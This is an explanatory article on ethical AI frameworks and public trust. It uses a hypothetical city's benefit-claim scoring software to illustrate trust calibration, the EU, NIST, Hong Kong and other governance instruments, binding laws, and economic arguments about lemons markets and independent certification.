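# Ethical AI frameworks and public trust in systems that act for people

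## Ethical AI, trust and trustworthiness

Governments, standards bodies and companies mostly use the phrase "ethical AI" to mean a set of standards and processes that an organisation follows so that its artificial intelligence systems deserve and keep the public's trust. The subject covers software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as programs that screen benefit claims. It also covers AI agents, which act for someone with little supervision, for example by sending messages or making purchases.

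Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 50,000 households but has the staff to check only a few thousand claims a year. It buys software that scores every claim by how likely it is to contain an error, and investigators check the claims with the highest scores. Those claimants must send in bank statements and answer questions, and may spend weeks worrying about the rent. They cannot look inside the software, and they cannot opt out of it, because nobody else pays the benefit.

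A similar case is under way in Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. In November 2026 the DWP was testing an AI model that picks out claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says that staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. A review can show that a claimant receives too much or too little, or that there may be fraud, according to *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Welfare Benefits Unit, a British organisation that trains benefits advisers.

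A month before the news of the trial, a member of parliament asked the department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what share of the referrals proved justified, and how the rates differed between groups that equality law protects. The department replied that it uses no such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave no figures by group. The reply is compatible with the trial, since choosing a claim for review is a different step from referring it for fraud investigation. A claimant who receives the letter can do little to check either statement.

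Ethical AI here refers to what an organisation does before and after it starts using such software. The city might write down what the software is for, test whether it treats similar households alike, put a named official in charge and give claimants a way to object. The Digital Policy Office's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), originally for government departments in Hong Kong, combines a list of principles with a governance structure, a practice guide and an assessment form. Such measures are not a theory of right and wrong, so the city could complete every step of its framework without answering a philosopher who objects to policing poor households by score at all.

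### Whom a system acts for

A system acts on behalf of a person or organisation when it does something they would otherwise have done themselves, and the action counts as theirs. The city's software acts for the city because its score replaces a clerk's judgement about which files look odd. An AI agent that books a hotel acts for the traveller, who is charged whether or not the agent took account of the cancellation terms.

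The person a system acts for, the organisation that runs it and the people it affects may all differ. In the hotel booking, they are the traveller, the company that operates the agent and the hotel's staff. The city's software acts for the city, which also runs it, and affects claimants. Claimants also have an interest in the software working well, since the scheme exists for them and a review can uncover an underpayment. In its guidance on AI ethics, the UAE Government also distinguishes the developer, which designs, builds or maintains a system, from the operator, which uses it and decides whether a proposed use should go ahead. If the city buys its software, the supplier may know the faults best, but only the city can stop using it.

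Whether people trust the system depends on which people are meant, since investigators may be content with scores that claimants dread.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or institution whose conduct they cannot fully check. This definition follows *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which describes a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party" whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Vulnerability means having something to lose. A claimant who could inspect the scoring software and reverse any score would hardly need to trust it.

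Trustworthiness is the degree to which the system or institution deserves that trust, whatever people think of it. It is always relative to a task. Bareis, in *The trustification of AI* (2024), uses a formula from the philosophy of technology in which one party is trustworthy for a particular person with regard to a particular performance. The city's software might be good at spotting out-of-date rent figures and hopeless at spotting undeclared income. (Whether a machine can be an object of trust at all is in dispute, since on the view that Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, set out, trust is reliance plus some "extra factor".)

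Reliance is acting on a system's output. It is easier to measure than trust because an observer can see it, but either can occur without the other. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automatic machinery, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and people act on that intention as far as circumstances allow. Operators may trust an automatic controller but not use it because they have no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

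The gap between cooperation and trust is widest for people who have no choice. Mayer and colleagues point out that people may cooperate with a party they do not trust because of control mechanisms or a lack of alternatives. A claimant who answers every letter promptly may do so because their rent depends on it, so a high rate of compliance is poor evidence that claimants trust the city. Predictability is no substitute for trust either. If a manager always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, but they will not trust the manager with bad news.

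Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's performance. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They also define two further measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the share of real errors among the city's high-scoring claims fell from 60% to 30% and investigators' confidence barely moved, resolution would be poor, even if their confidence was about right on average. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or time. With high specificity, an investigator might trust the software about rent, doubt it about income, and doubt it more in the month after the benefit rules change.

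British benefit reviewers found 20% of the claims they examined in 2024-25 to be incorrect, fewer than the department had expected, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor. An investigator whose trust in the selection was calibrated to that record would open each file expecting the claim to be correct. The figure covers the whole review programme and predates the reported AI trial, but it provides a baseline for judging the new model. If the model raised the share to 40%, the same number of reviews would find twice as many errors, and the number of claimants reviewed despite having a correct claim would fall from 80 in every 100 to 60.

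The same report also shows that "how well it performs" depends on the measure. The National Audit Office puts the programme's savings over three years at £581 million, 11% above the department's forecast. But the programme did worse than planned on the share of reviewed claims that turned out to be wrong. A finance official and a claimant could each have well-calibrated trust in the selection and still disagree about it, because they want different things from it. Neither figure shows how the burden of needless reviews falls on different groups.

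### Four combinations

People may or may not trust a system, and the system may or may not deserve it, which gives four combinations.

| | The system is trustworthy | The system is not trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Investigators follow scores after checks on past claims have shown that the software finds real errors | A ship's crew leaves the course to a navigation system that has malfunctioned |
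| **People do not trust it** | Paper-mill operators reject automatic controllers that could have helped them | Claimants contest scores from software whose makers used only another city's records |

In one real case from Lee and See, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Engineers call this misuse, meaning reliance on automation where it is inappropriate. Disuse is the opposite failure, in which people reject what a machine can do. In another of Lee and See's real cases, paper mill operators turned down automated controllers. This caused no damage, but the mills risked losing the benefits of the equipment.

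Both failures could occur in the city, where investigators' misjudgements would harm claimants. An investigator who overtrusts the software may read a high score as a sign of guilt and press a household whose claim is correct. One who distrusts good software may go back to hunches, question more people with correct claims and miss more underpayments. Claimants can misjudge the system too, and those who wrongly fear it might stop claiming money they are entitled to.

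Distrust can also do harm beyond the single case. Bareis describes how, after a scandal, users may reject applications, boycott providers and question whether a government can regulate the technology. But Bareis adds that distrust can be healthy, since citizens who voice it may expose badly executed systems or empty rhetoric. The claimants in the table's last cell are right to object, and a campaign that persuaded them to trust the software without changing it would leave them worse off.

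Official guidance does not always distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Australia's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* starts by noting that trust in AI is low and that community trust is key to adoption. This is a reason to seek more trust, but it is a reason to seek better systems only if people trust better systems more.

People who trust a trustworthy system may be right only by luck. A claimant who trusts the software because the letter carries the city's crest would trust bad software just as readily. But people who are inclined to trust are not necessarily careless. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman measured people's general inclination to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more trusting participants caught 53.4% of its failures and the less trusting ones caught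 18.7%. Lee and See had not expected this, and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, though this still needs to be investigated.

### Whom people trust, and on what grounds

A claimant who says "I don't trust it" may mean the software, the firm that built it, the city that runs it or the regulator meant to oversee them all. In an essay for the Technical University of Munich, Kara argues that trust in AI depends on much more than the algorithm, including who developed it, who profits from it and which regulations apply. These kinds of trust can vary independently. The research that Lee and See review found no reliable link between people's general trust in institutions and their trust in a specific partner. It also found that employees judge a supervisor and an organisation on different grounds.

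People can accept a system they don't understand because they trust whoever oversees it. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, a claimant who thinks little of a city's scoring software might still accept its use because an independent tribunal can overturn decisions based on its scores. The claimant is trusting the tribunal, so that trust would be misplaced if the tribunal approved whatever the city put before it, even if the software were excellent.

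Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier theories, some with as many as ten factors, and concluded that three explain most of what makes a party seem trustworthy.

Ability is competence in a particular field, and it does not carry over to others. Benevolence is the belief that the trustee wants to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the belief that the trustee keeps to a set of principles the person trusting finds acceptable. A company that consistently put profit first would therefore lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejected that principle.

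Ability, integrity and benevolence are judged by perception, so people can be wrong about them, and a party can seem strong on one and weak on another. Claimants might grant that the city's software finds errors (ability) and that officials follow their published rules (integrity), but still believe that the city bought it to cut spending at their expense (a lack of benevolence). Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people have little to go on besides reputation and other people's reports, and benevolence to matter more as they gain direct experience. Trust also depends on how readily a person trusts others in general.

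The model of trust based on ability, integrity and benevolence was designed for two people in a workplace, each able to act with intent, and it fits a city or a company better than it fits software. Lee and See adapt it to machines by replacing ability with performance (what the automation does), integrity with process (how it works) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers made it). Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several of these and fragile when it rests on only one.

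Ethical AI frameworks are meant to supply such grounds mainly through documentation, testing and internal review. Documentation describes matters such as the data behind a system, its intended use and its known limits. Testing means running the system on chosen cases to see how often it errs, or deliberately trying to make it misbehave. In internal review, staff of the organisation that builds or deploys a system examine the plan for it and may ask for changes or stop it. Test results bear most directly on ability, while documentation and review bear more on integrity because they let someone compare what an organisation promised with what it did. Benevolence is harder to demonstrate through procedures, and Lee and See cite research suggesting that enforcing procedures to demonstrate reliability may fail to win trust if people's concerns about values are not addressed.

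To study whether people trust AI systems in proportion to how well the systems perform, researchers can vary a system's accuracy and measure whether trust and reliance change with it. Finding out whether documentation, testing and internal review make systems more trustworthy requires different evidence. The city would need to know whether fewer households with correct claims had to prove them correct after it adopted its framework. Public opinion and the amount of paperwork would not show this.

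## What ethical AI frameworks require

### How "trustworthy AI" became a policy term

Today's ethical AI frameworks take much of their vocabulary from guidelines published in April 2019. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked its High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 appointed advisers, to write them. The group chose the term "trustworthy AI" for AI that obeys the law, respects ethical values, and works reliably in its technical and social setting. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists seven requirements a system should meet before it counts as trustworthy. The city with the claim-scoring software could try to meet them in the ways shown on the right.

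| Requirement | What it covers | Example from the city |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People make informed decisions and keep control of the system | Investigators can set a score aside |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, security and a fallback plan | Clerks can go back to choosing claims by hand |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality and legitimate access | Only staff on the case can open bank statements |
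| Transparency | Traceable decisions, with explanations that suit the audience | The letter tells claimants that software chose their claim |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, access for everyone, a say for those affected | The city compares needless reviews across groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on society, nature and future generations | The city checks whether fear of reviews deters people from claiming |
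| Accountability | Responsibility, auditability and redress | A named official answers for errors, and claimants can appeal |

Whoever applies these broad requirements must work out most of the details. The expert group therefore drew up a checklist that developers and users of AI can use to assess their own systems. Organisations tested it between June and December 2019, and the group presented the final version in July 2020. Both the guidelines and the checklist are voluntary.

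The OECD and the G20 both adopted the term "trustworthy AI" in 2019. US policy documents soon did the same, often without the EU's seven requirements. One member of the expert group disliked the term from the start. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, this member calls the idea "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy, and describes the guidelines as a compromise but still the best text on the subject anywhere.

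### From a list of values to a way of working

The expert group described what a good system is like. Later instruments deal more with what an organisation has to do to get one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under the framework, trustworthy systems are valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. This list overlaps heavily with the EU's, but NIST added four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a summary for software architects, gives the purpose of each.

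In the city, governing would mean setting a policy on AI and making a named official responsible for the scoring software. Mapping would mean recording that the software selects claims for review, that it affects 50,000 households and that a supplier built it. Staff would measure its risks by comparing its scores with the results of past reviews. Officials would manage those risks by deciding which problems to fix first and what to do if a fault appeared after launch. Governing applies throughout, while the other three functions apply to particular systems.

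NIST's framework is voluntary, and it does not rank the characteristics. If a simple scoring rule is easy to explain but misses errors that a complex model would catch, the city has to settle the trade-off itself. NIST presents the framework as part of a larger effort to build trust in AI. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director at the time, called that trust necessary for society to accept the technology widely.

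That same year, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, which made it possible for an outside body to examine and certify an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and routines for improvement. The certificate covers the organisation, not any one product. If the city's supplier holds one, the city knows that the supplier has procedures for managing AI, but it still has to check whether the software picks the right claims in this city.

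### One framework, step by step

Hong Kong's Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework is detailed enough to show how a project would pass through it. Version 2.0 dates from December 2025. According to the lawyer Wu, in *Hong Kong’s emerging AI governance framework*, the framework also became a reference that month for any organisation operating AI systems in Hong Kong. In May 2026, Hong Kong's acting commissioner for digital policy, Cheung (2026), presented it as current guidance in *Pragmatic Approach in AI Governance*, alongside a plan to make the territory a global hub for AI.

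The Digital Policy Office's framework has twelve principles, most of which have a counterpart in the EU's list. It puts two of them first, one on transparency and one on reliability and security. The office reasons that nobody can verify whether an unreliable system has followed the other principles, such as fairness. Staff apply the principles to a project by completing a form, the AI Application Impact Assessment, which asks for written answers to 58 questions.

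If the city adopted this form, the project team, which builds or buys the system, would fill it in. This team can include contractors and the officials who will use the software. A project steering committee and an assurance team would set the acceptance criteria, review the answers and sign off the system. The IT board, or the chief information officer where there is no board, would also review high-risk projects.

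#### Before the project starts

The team begins with eight screening questions, and a single yes generally makes the project high-risk. They cover:

- intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation
- the first use of AI in a social field
- autonomous decisions with serious consequences
- sensitive personal data
- complex decisions
- systematic monitoring of people
- scoring of individuals
- personal data on a large scale, or combined data sets

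The city's software scores individuals, so the project is high-risk. The Digital Policy Office lists fraud checks on a bank's customers as an example of a high-risk project. Promising that staff will make all the decisions, as the DWP did about its trial, would not change the classification.

Next the team writes down the software's purpose, its success criteria, its benefits and risks for each group it affects, and who makes the final decisions about it. The team must also define fairness for this project. The city might define it to mean that claimants with correct claims are equally likely to face a needless review, whichever group they belong to. The IT board must endorse the assessment before work begins. If all eight screening answers had been no, the steering committee's endorsement would have been enough.

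#### During design and purchase

The team now reports where the data come from, whether they represent people of different sexes, races, ages and incomes, and how it will test for fairness. It states how much humans will be involved and whether they have been trained to oversee the system. It also compares the software with more manual alternatives on accuracy, cost and risk. In the city, the obvious comparison is with clerks who use a short checklist to choose files.

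The city is buying its software, so the team must also answer questions about suppliers before the purchase. It should ask for detailed documentation and check how well the supplier's model suits the city's data. If the supplier cannot provide the documents, the city may decide to accept the risk. As one remedy, the Digital Policy Office suggests using models without this documentation only for applications that trigger none of the screening questions, which would exclude software that scores benefit claimants.

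#### Before launch

The team reports how it tested the model, using measures such as precision and recall. Precision is the share of selected claims that contain an error. Recall is the share of all incorrect claims that the software selects. If the software selected 3,000 claims and 1,200 of them contained errors, precision would be 40%. If the city's 50,000 claims included 4,000 incorrect ones, the software would have missed 2,800 of them, and recall would be 30%. To estimate recall, the city would need to check a random sample of the claims that the software did not select.

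The team should also say whether performance differs between groups, such as those that equality law protects. It describes its plan for incidents, including how to stop the system safely, and how the city will explain the software to the people it affects. The steering committee then reviews the whole form again.

#### After launch

A maintenance team updates the form every year, or sooner if the system undergoes a major change. The team reports serious problems to a maintenance board and the IT board. Models tend to lose accuracy as conditions change. For example, a model trained on last year's claims might become less accurate after a change in rents or benefit rules. The Digital Policy Office therefore recommends continuous monitoring and regular retraining.

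#### What can stop the project

The IT board can withhold its endorsement at the start, and the steering committee makes a go or no-go decision at each phase. No test result stops a project automatically. If the team has not followed a recommended practice and has found negative impacts, it can present a plan to reduce them or explain in writing why the project should continue. In the Digital Policy Office's example, the team has not done bias tests, and the committee weighs the benefits, risks and impacts to decide whether the project can proceed or the team must do the tests first.

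Suppose the tests showed that single parents with correct claims were twice as likely to be reviewed as other claimants with correct claims. The committee could send the software back to the supplier or accept a written argument that the savings justify the difference. Discrimination law might prohibit accepting that argument, but the procedure for completing the form would allow it.

The last question on the form sets the highest standard. Approval should rest on demonstrated "net positive benefit outcomes (tangible benefits to people)". But the team first answers it before the project starts, when it can offer only a forecast, and updates the answer later. Unless the city runs a trial, the team cannot add evidence of how the software affected claimants until the yearly review.

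All the bodies that can approve or stop the project belong to the organisation running it. Outside advisers may sit on an ethics committee, but the committee is optional and only gives advice. The Digital Policy Office recommends that organisations "consider" hiring independent auditors. Staff keep a copy of the form at each review, but the procedure does not require the city to publish it.

Redress gets less attention than review. The team has to say whether users can challenge a decision, but the users of this software are investigators, so a hasty team might describe a feedback button for staff. A careful team would plan an appeal route for claimants, because the notes to another question mention recourse for people who think the system assessed them wrongly or unfairly.

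#### Australia and Ontario

Australia's assurance framework leaves more to each government than Hong Kong's procedure does. The Australian Department of Finance lists five "cornerstones": governance, data governance, a risk-based approach, standards and procurement. It suggests self-assessment, with further reviews as a system moves from one phase to the next. For high-risk uses, it says governments should consider an internal or external review body, whereas Hong Kong requires the IT board's endorsement.

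The Australian guidance covers purchasing well. It advises governments to consider asking for proof of performance tests throughout a system's life, and to find out whether the supplier could support a review if someone raised concerns. That support would help the city if a claimant complained and only the supplier could explain the score.

Ontario's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, in force since December 2024, requires provincial ministries and agencies to manage the risks of AI and disclose their use of it.

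### Which requirements are binding

Most of the frameworks and standards so far are voluntary. The EU guidelines and the NIST, Hong Kong and Australian frameworks are guidance, although AI projects must still obey existing laws, such as those on privacy and discrimination. ISO/IEC 42001 is also voluntary, unless a customer or contract requires it.

The EU's AI Act turns much of the expert group's list into law. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, make their systems accurate and secure, and allow for human oversight. They will also have to monitor their systems in use and report serious incidents. The Act's listed high-risk uses include evaluating people's eligibility for benefits on behalf of public authorities, so a European city that scored claims might well fall under it. For most of the listed uses, suppliers assess their own systems'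 compliance.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Older papers give August 2026 as the starting date, as does *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which came out in the same month as the change.

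EU law already reaches the developers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different uses. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web (August 2026) describes these powers in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

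Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage their models' risks. It also protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*.

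Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits begin in 2028. None of the three laws would apply to a city that merely buys software to score claims.

The White House has obtained voluntary promises from companies. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later,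 so the companies are due to choose their auditors before the standards have to be ready. Both dates come from *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

Documentation, testing, internal review, outside checks and redress appear in both voluntary and binding instruments, but to different degrees.

| Kind of requirement | Voluntary | Binding |
|---|---|---|
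| Documentation | Hong Kong's 58-question form | Ontario's duty to disclose AI use; safety frameworks in California and, from 2027, New York; EU technical documentation from December 2027 |
| Testing | NIST's "measure" function; Hong Kong's accuracy and fairness tests | EU duties on accuracy and security from December 2027 |
| Internal review | The EU group's checklist; Hong Kong's go or no-go decisions; safety teams under the White House accord | EU suppliers' assessments of their own high-risk systems from December 2027 |
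| Outside checks | ISO/IEC 42001 certification; Hong Kong's optional ethics committee; auditors under the White House accord | The Commission's power to evaluate general-purpose models; Illinois's annual audits from 2028 |
| Redress | The EU group's accountability requirement; Hong Kong's question about challenges to decisions | Mostly older law, such as rights of appeal and rules on privacy and discrimination |

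The binding outside checks in the table apply to companies that develop powerful models. For a claim-scoring system, the supplier and the city's own staff would do most of the checking.

### Ten instruments compared

Papakonstantinou and colleagues examined ten instruments: the AI Act's high-risk rules, NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001, guidance from UNESCO and the OECD, Canada's impact assessment for government systems, a safety benchmark, a professional certification scheme, a Swiss consumer label and Microsoft's set of tools for developers. They used public documents to rate each instrument as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. Their ratings add up as follows.

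| Dimension | Strong | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Measurement | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Assurance | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Coverage of the system's life cycle | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Legitimacy with the people affected | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Signal that buyers and the public can use | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Impact | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Papakonstantinou and colleagues conclude that the instruments govern processes and manage risk well, which is mainly what their designers intended. None of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. An organisation could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act's high-risk rules and NIST's framework with a product that has no measurable benefit. In the city, that might be software with complete paperwork that finds no more errors than the clerks did before. The people whom AI affects most also have the least say in these instruments. UNESCO's method,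 which involves communities in the assessment, is the only one rated strong on legitimacy in the comparison.

The ratings are judgements, and the paper is slightly inconsistent about them, since the text mentions eight dimensions and the table has seven. The paper also advocates independent certification based on outcomes, which would fill the gap it reports. But readers can check the central finding against the documents, because it concerns what they require.

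The last question in Hong Kong's framework, which is not among the ten, does call for demonstrated benefit. The team seeking approval for its project demonstrates that benefit, and colleagues in the same organisation decide whether the demonstration is good enough.

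## The argument that good process earns trust, and its critics

Most ethical AI frameworks set out what an organisation should do but not why doing it should earn trust. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock consider criteria such as fairness, accountability and transparency valuable, but say that nobody who proposes them has explained why meeting them makes a system worthy of trust. An argument that provides this explanation needs three premises.

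| Premise | In the city that scores benefit claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The processes find faults and remove them | Tests show that the software picks too many single parents, and the supplier corrects it | Comparisons of what happened to people with and without the processes |
| Outsiders can tell whether an organisation carried the processes out | A charity can check that the tests took place and what they found | Records open to inspection, and checks on whether they are complete and true |
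| People adjust their trust accordingly | Claimants worry less about software that passed and object to software that failed | Experiments and surveys in which trust rises with good process and falls without it |

The consequences depend on which premise is false. If people see the processes and feel reassured but the faults remain, the framework produces misplaced trust. If outsiders can't tell which organisations carried out the processes, careful ones get no credit. And if good processes don't change how much people trust the systems, the systems may improve while public opinion stays the same.

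### Process and outcome

Critics of the claim that process removes faults usually object that a process is distinct from its result. Papakonstantinou and colleagues separate "responsible AI", which concerns what organisations do internally, from "trustworthy AI", which concerns results that outsiders can verify. They quote the philosopher Buijsman, who argues that people learn nothing about the results from an account of the steps taken.

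Amsterdam's public register of algorithms had an entry of this kind in April 2024, for software that estimated the risk of illegal holiday rentals. Under the heading "Performance", the city explained which type of model the software used and how its developers had tried to keep the model from fitting old data too closely. The city gave no accuracy figure, so readers could tell that the developers knew about this common fault but not whether they had avoided it.

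A committee such as Hong Kong's can also find bias in a system and approve it anyway. A study showing that reviewers spot many problems would therefore support only half of the premise, because it would not show that those problems get fixed.

Defenders of process can reply that the city has little besides process to judge by when it decides whether to launch the software, because no claimant has yet received a letter. It can test the software on old claims, but the test won't show whether investigators will treat a high score as proof of guilt, or whether worried families will stop claiming. To judge those risks, it can only ask whether the people in charge thought about them and prepared.

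That reply is sound, but it makes process evidence depend on outcome evidence from earlier systems. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI with cars. Buyers trust a new model because it has passed established safety tests and because someone tracks incidents until the model is retired. Long experience links those tests to what happens on the road. Similarly, a city that adopts a fairness review has good reason to expect fewer needless investigations if other cities found fewer after adopting one. If no city counted them, the review may still be sensible, but the city can only guess at its effect.

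### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gave economists a standard model of what happens when buyers can't tell careful makers from careless ones. Its example is used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a defective car). The owner knows how well the car runs and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

Imagine a market for claim-scoring software in which half the systems are sound and half are not. A sound system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to build. An unsound one is worth 20 and costs 10. If buyers could tell them apart, makers could sell both at a profit. Since they can't, they pay at most the average value:

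0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60

At that price the maker of a sound system loses 10 on every sale, so it stops building them. Buyers then realise that only unsound systems remain, and the price falls to 20. Each sound system that nobody builds is a loss of 30, the difference between its value and its cost.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written when Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz won the Nobel prize in economics, explains that, in general, good sellers leave a market when a good unit is worth more to them than the average unit is to buyers. In this example, the cost of 70 is the seller's valuation. The average value to buyers would reach 70 if 62.5% of the systems were sound, so a market with enough good makers survives without any seal.

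With many grades of quality, the outcome can be worse. In Akerlof's own example, the quality of the cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price *p*, only owners of cars with a quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which buyers value at three-quarters of *p*. Buyers therefore refuse to pay any price, and no car is sold, although every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

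Papakonstantinou and colleagues think an AI firm that pays for safety teams, ethics boards and red teaming (attempts to make its own system misbehave) cannot charge more for the result, because its rivals use the same marketing language. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and it measured opinions rather than investments, but the results fit a market where buyers want quality and can't tell which products have it.

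Akerlof's model fits less well when makers don't know how good their product is either. A supplier knows how much it spent on testing, but may have little idea how its software will perform on another city's claims. In the model, trade survives when both sides know equally little. Someone would have to learn more about the software, for instance through a trial, before a seal could add anything.

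### What makes a seal informative

Suppose buyers will pay 100 for a system with a seal of quality and 20 for one without. The seal is then worth 80 to the maker of an unsound system, so it must cost that maker more than 80 if it is to mark only sound systems. It must also cost the maker of a sound system no more than 30, which is the maker's profit at a price of 100 before paying for the seal.

| What the seal requires | Cost to a sound maker | Cost to an unsound maker | Result |
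|---|---|---|---|
| Standard paperwork | 5 | 5 | Everyone gets the seal, and buyers learn nothing |
| An audit that is hard to fool | 10 | 90 | Only sound systems carry the seal |
| A very long audit | 40 | 120 | Nobody gets the seal, since sound makers would lose 10 on each system |

Spence worked out the principle for the job market. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, a signal can succeed only if sending it is sufficiently harder for some senders than for others. In Spence's model, education teaches workers nothing useful, but employers can still learn from it who is productive, because productive people find it easier to acquire. Similarly, an audit could help buyers without improving any system. It might also improve some systems, if fixing them were the easiest way to pass.

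Spence's model has another stable result, in which employers don't expect educated workers to be more productive, so nobody gets an education and nothing corrects the employers' belief. A good seal could fail in the same way if buyers ignored it from the start.

Voluntary disclosure may even put careful firms at a disadvantage to careless ones. A firm that candidly documents the limits of its system gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to its weaknesses, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, while a firm that writes little runs no such risk. Buyers who see a thin document can't tell whether the firm had little to report or was unwilling to report it.

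Akerlof describes other ways to deal with uncertain quality, such as guarantees, which move the risk to the seller. The city's supplier could promise to pay 90 if its software proved unsound. That promise would cost a maker of sound software nothing, and a maker of unsound software more than the 80 it hoped to gain. But somebody would have to find out later whether the software was sound, so a guarantee depends on good records of what happened after launch. Brand names also help, because disappointed customers can take their future business elsewhere.

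Claimants can't do that. In the lemons model, the buyer suffers from a bad purchase, whereas here the city pays for the software and claimants bear much of the harm. A seal with all the information the city wanted might cover savings but not needless reviews.

### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want an institution with no stake in the AI industry to certify systems. It would examine them in use, along with the staff and procedures around them, and look for benefits as well as harms. Its results would be comparable across systems and simple enough for buyers to act on. Certification would have several tiers. A supplier might earn the lowest with documents and test results, and a higher one by showing that cities using its software had sent fewer needless letters.

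The proposal is modeled on standards in other industries. LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, has four levels, and a building can earn one without excelling at everything. SOC 2, an auditing standard for companies that handle customers' data, is voluntary, but it spread quickly once large buyers began to insist on it. Cities could encourage certification of claim-scoring software in the same way, by refusing to buy any without a certificate.

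Critics may doubt that certifiers could measure what they need to. Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer that leading AI companies already produce much of the evidence, including evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records, so the main task is to standardise and verify it. But they also argue that most current evaluation measures a model's outputs in controlled settings and misses its effects on people. Verifying this evidence would show that it was genuine but would not make it relevant. The lowest tier could be close to the paperwork that costs everyone 5, and the scheme's value would depend on the higher tiers, where the measures are least developed.

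Another worry is capture, where the certifier comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. The effect depends on how many unsound systems it passes. Suppose the seal costs 10, equal numbers of sound and unsound systems apply, and every sound one passes. If the certifier also passes a quarter of the unsound systems, 80% of the systems with a seal are sound, and buyers will pay 84 for one. Sound makers, whose costs, including the seal, are 80, stay in business. If it passes half of the unsound systems, buyers will pay only about 73, and sound makers leave. A somewhat lax certifier is therefore still useful, but a very lax one brings back the lemons market.

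The proposed safeguards are governance in the public interest, openness about methods and conflicts of interest, outside oversight, and regular checks that different certifiers reach similar verdicts. Each adds another body that the public has to trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in a lecture published by the University of Cambridge, holds that the question of who will guard the guardians has no complete answer, because all guarantees are incomplete and at some point people have to trust someone. Akerlof was similarly concerned that the institutions that arise to vouch for quality can become concentrations of power.

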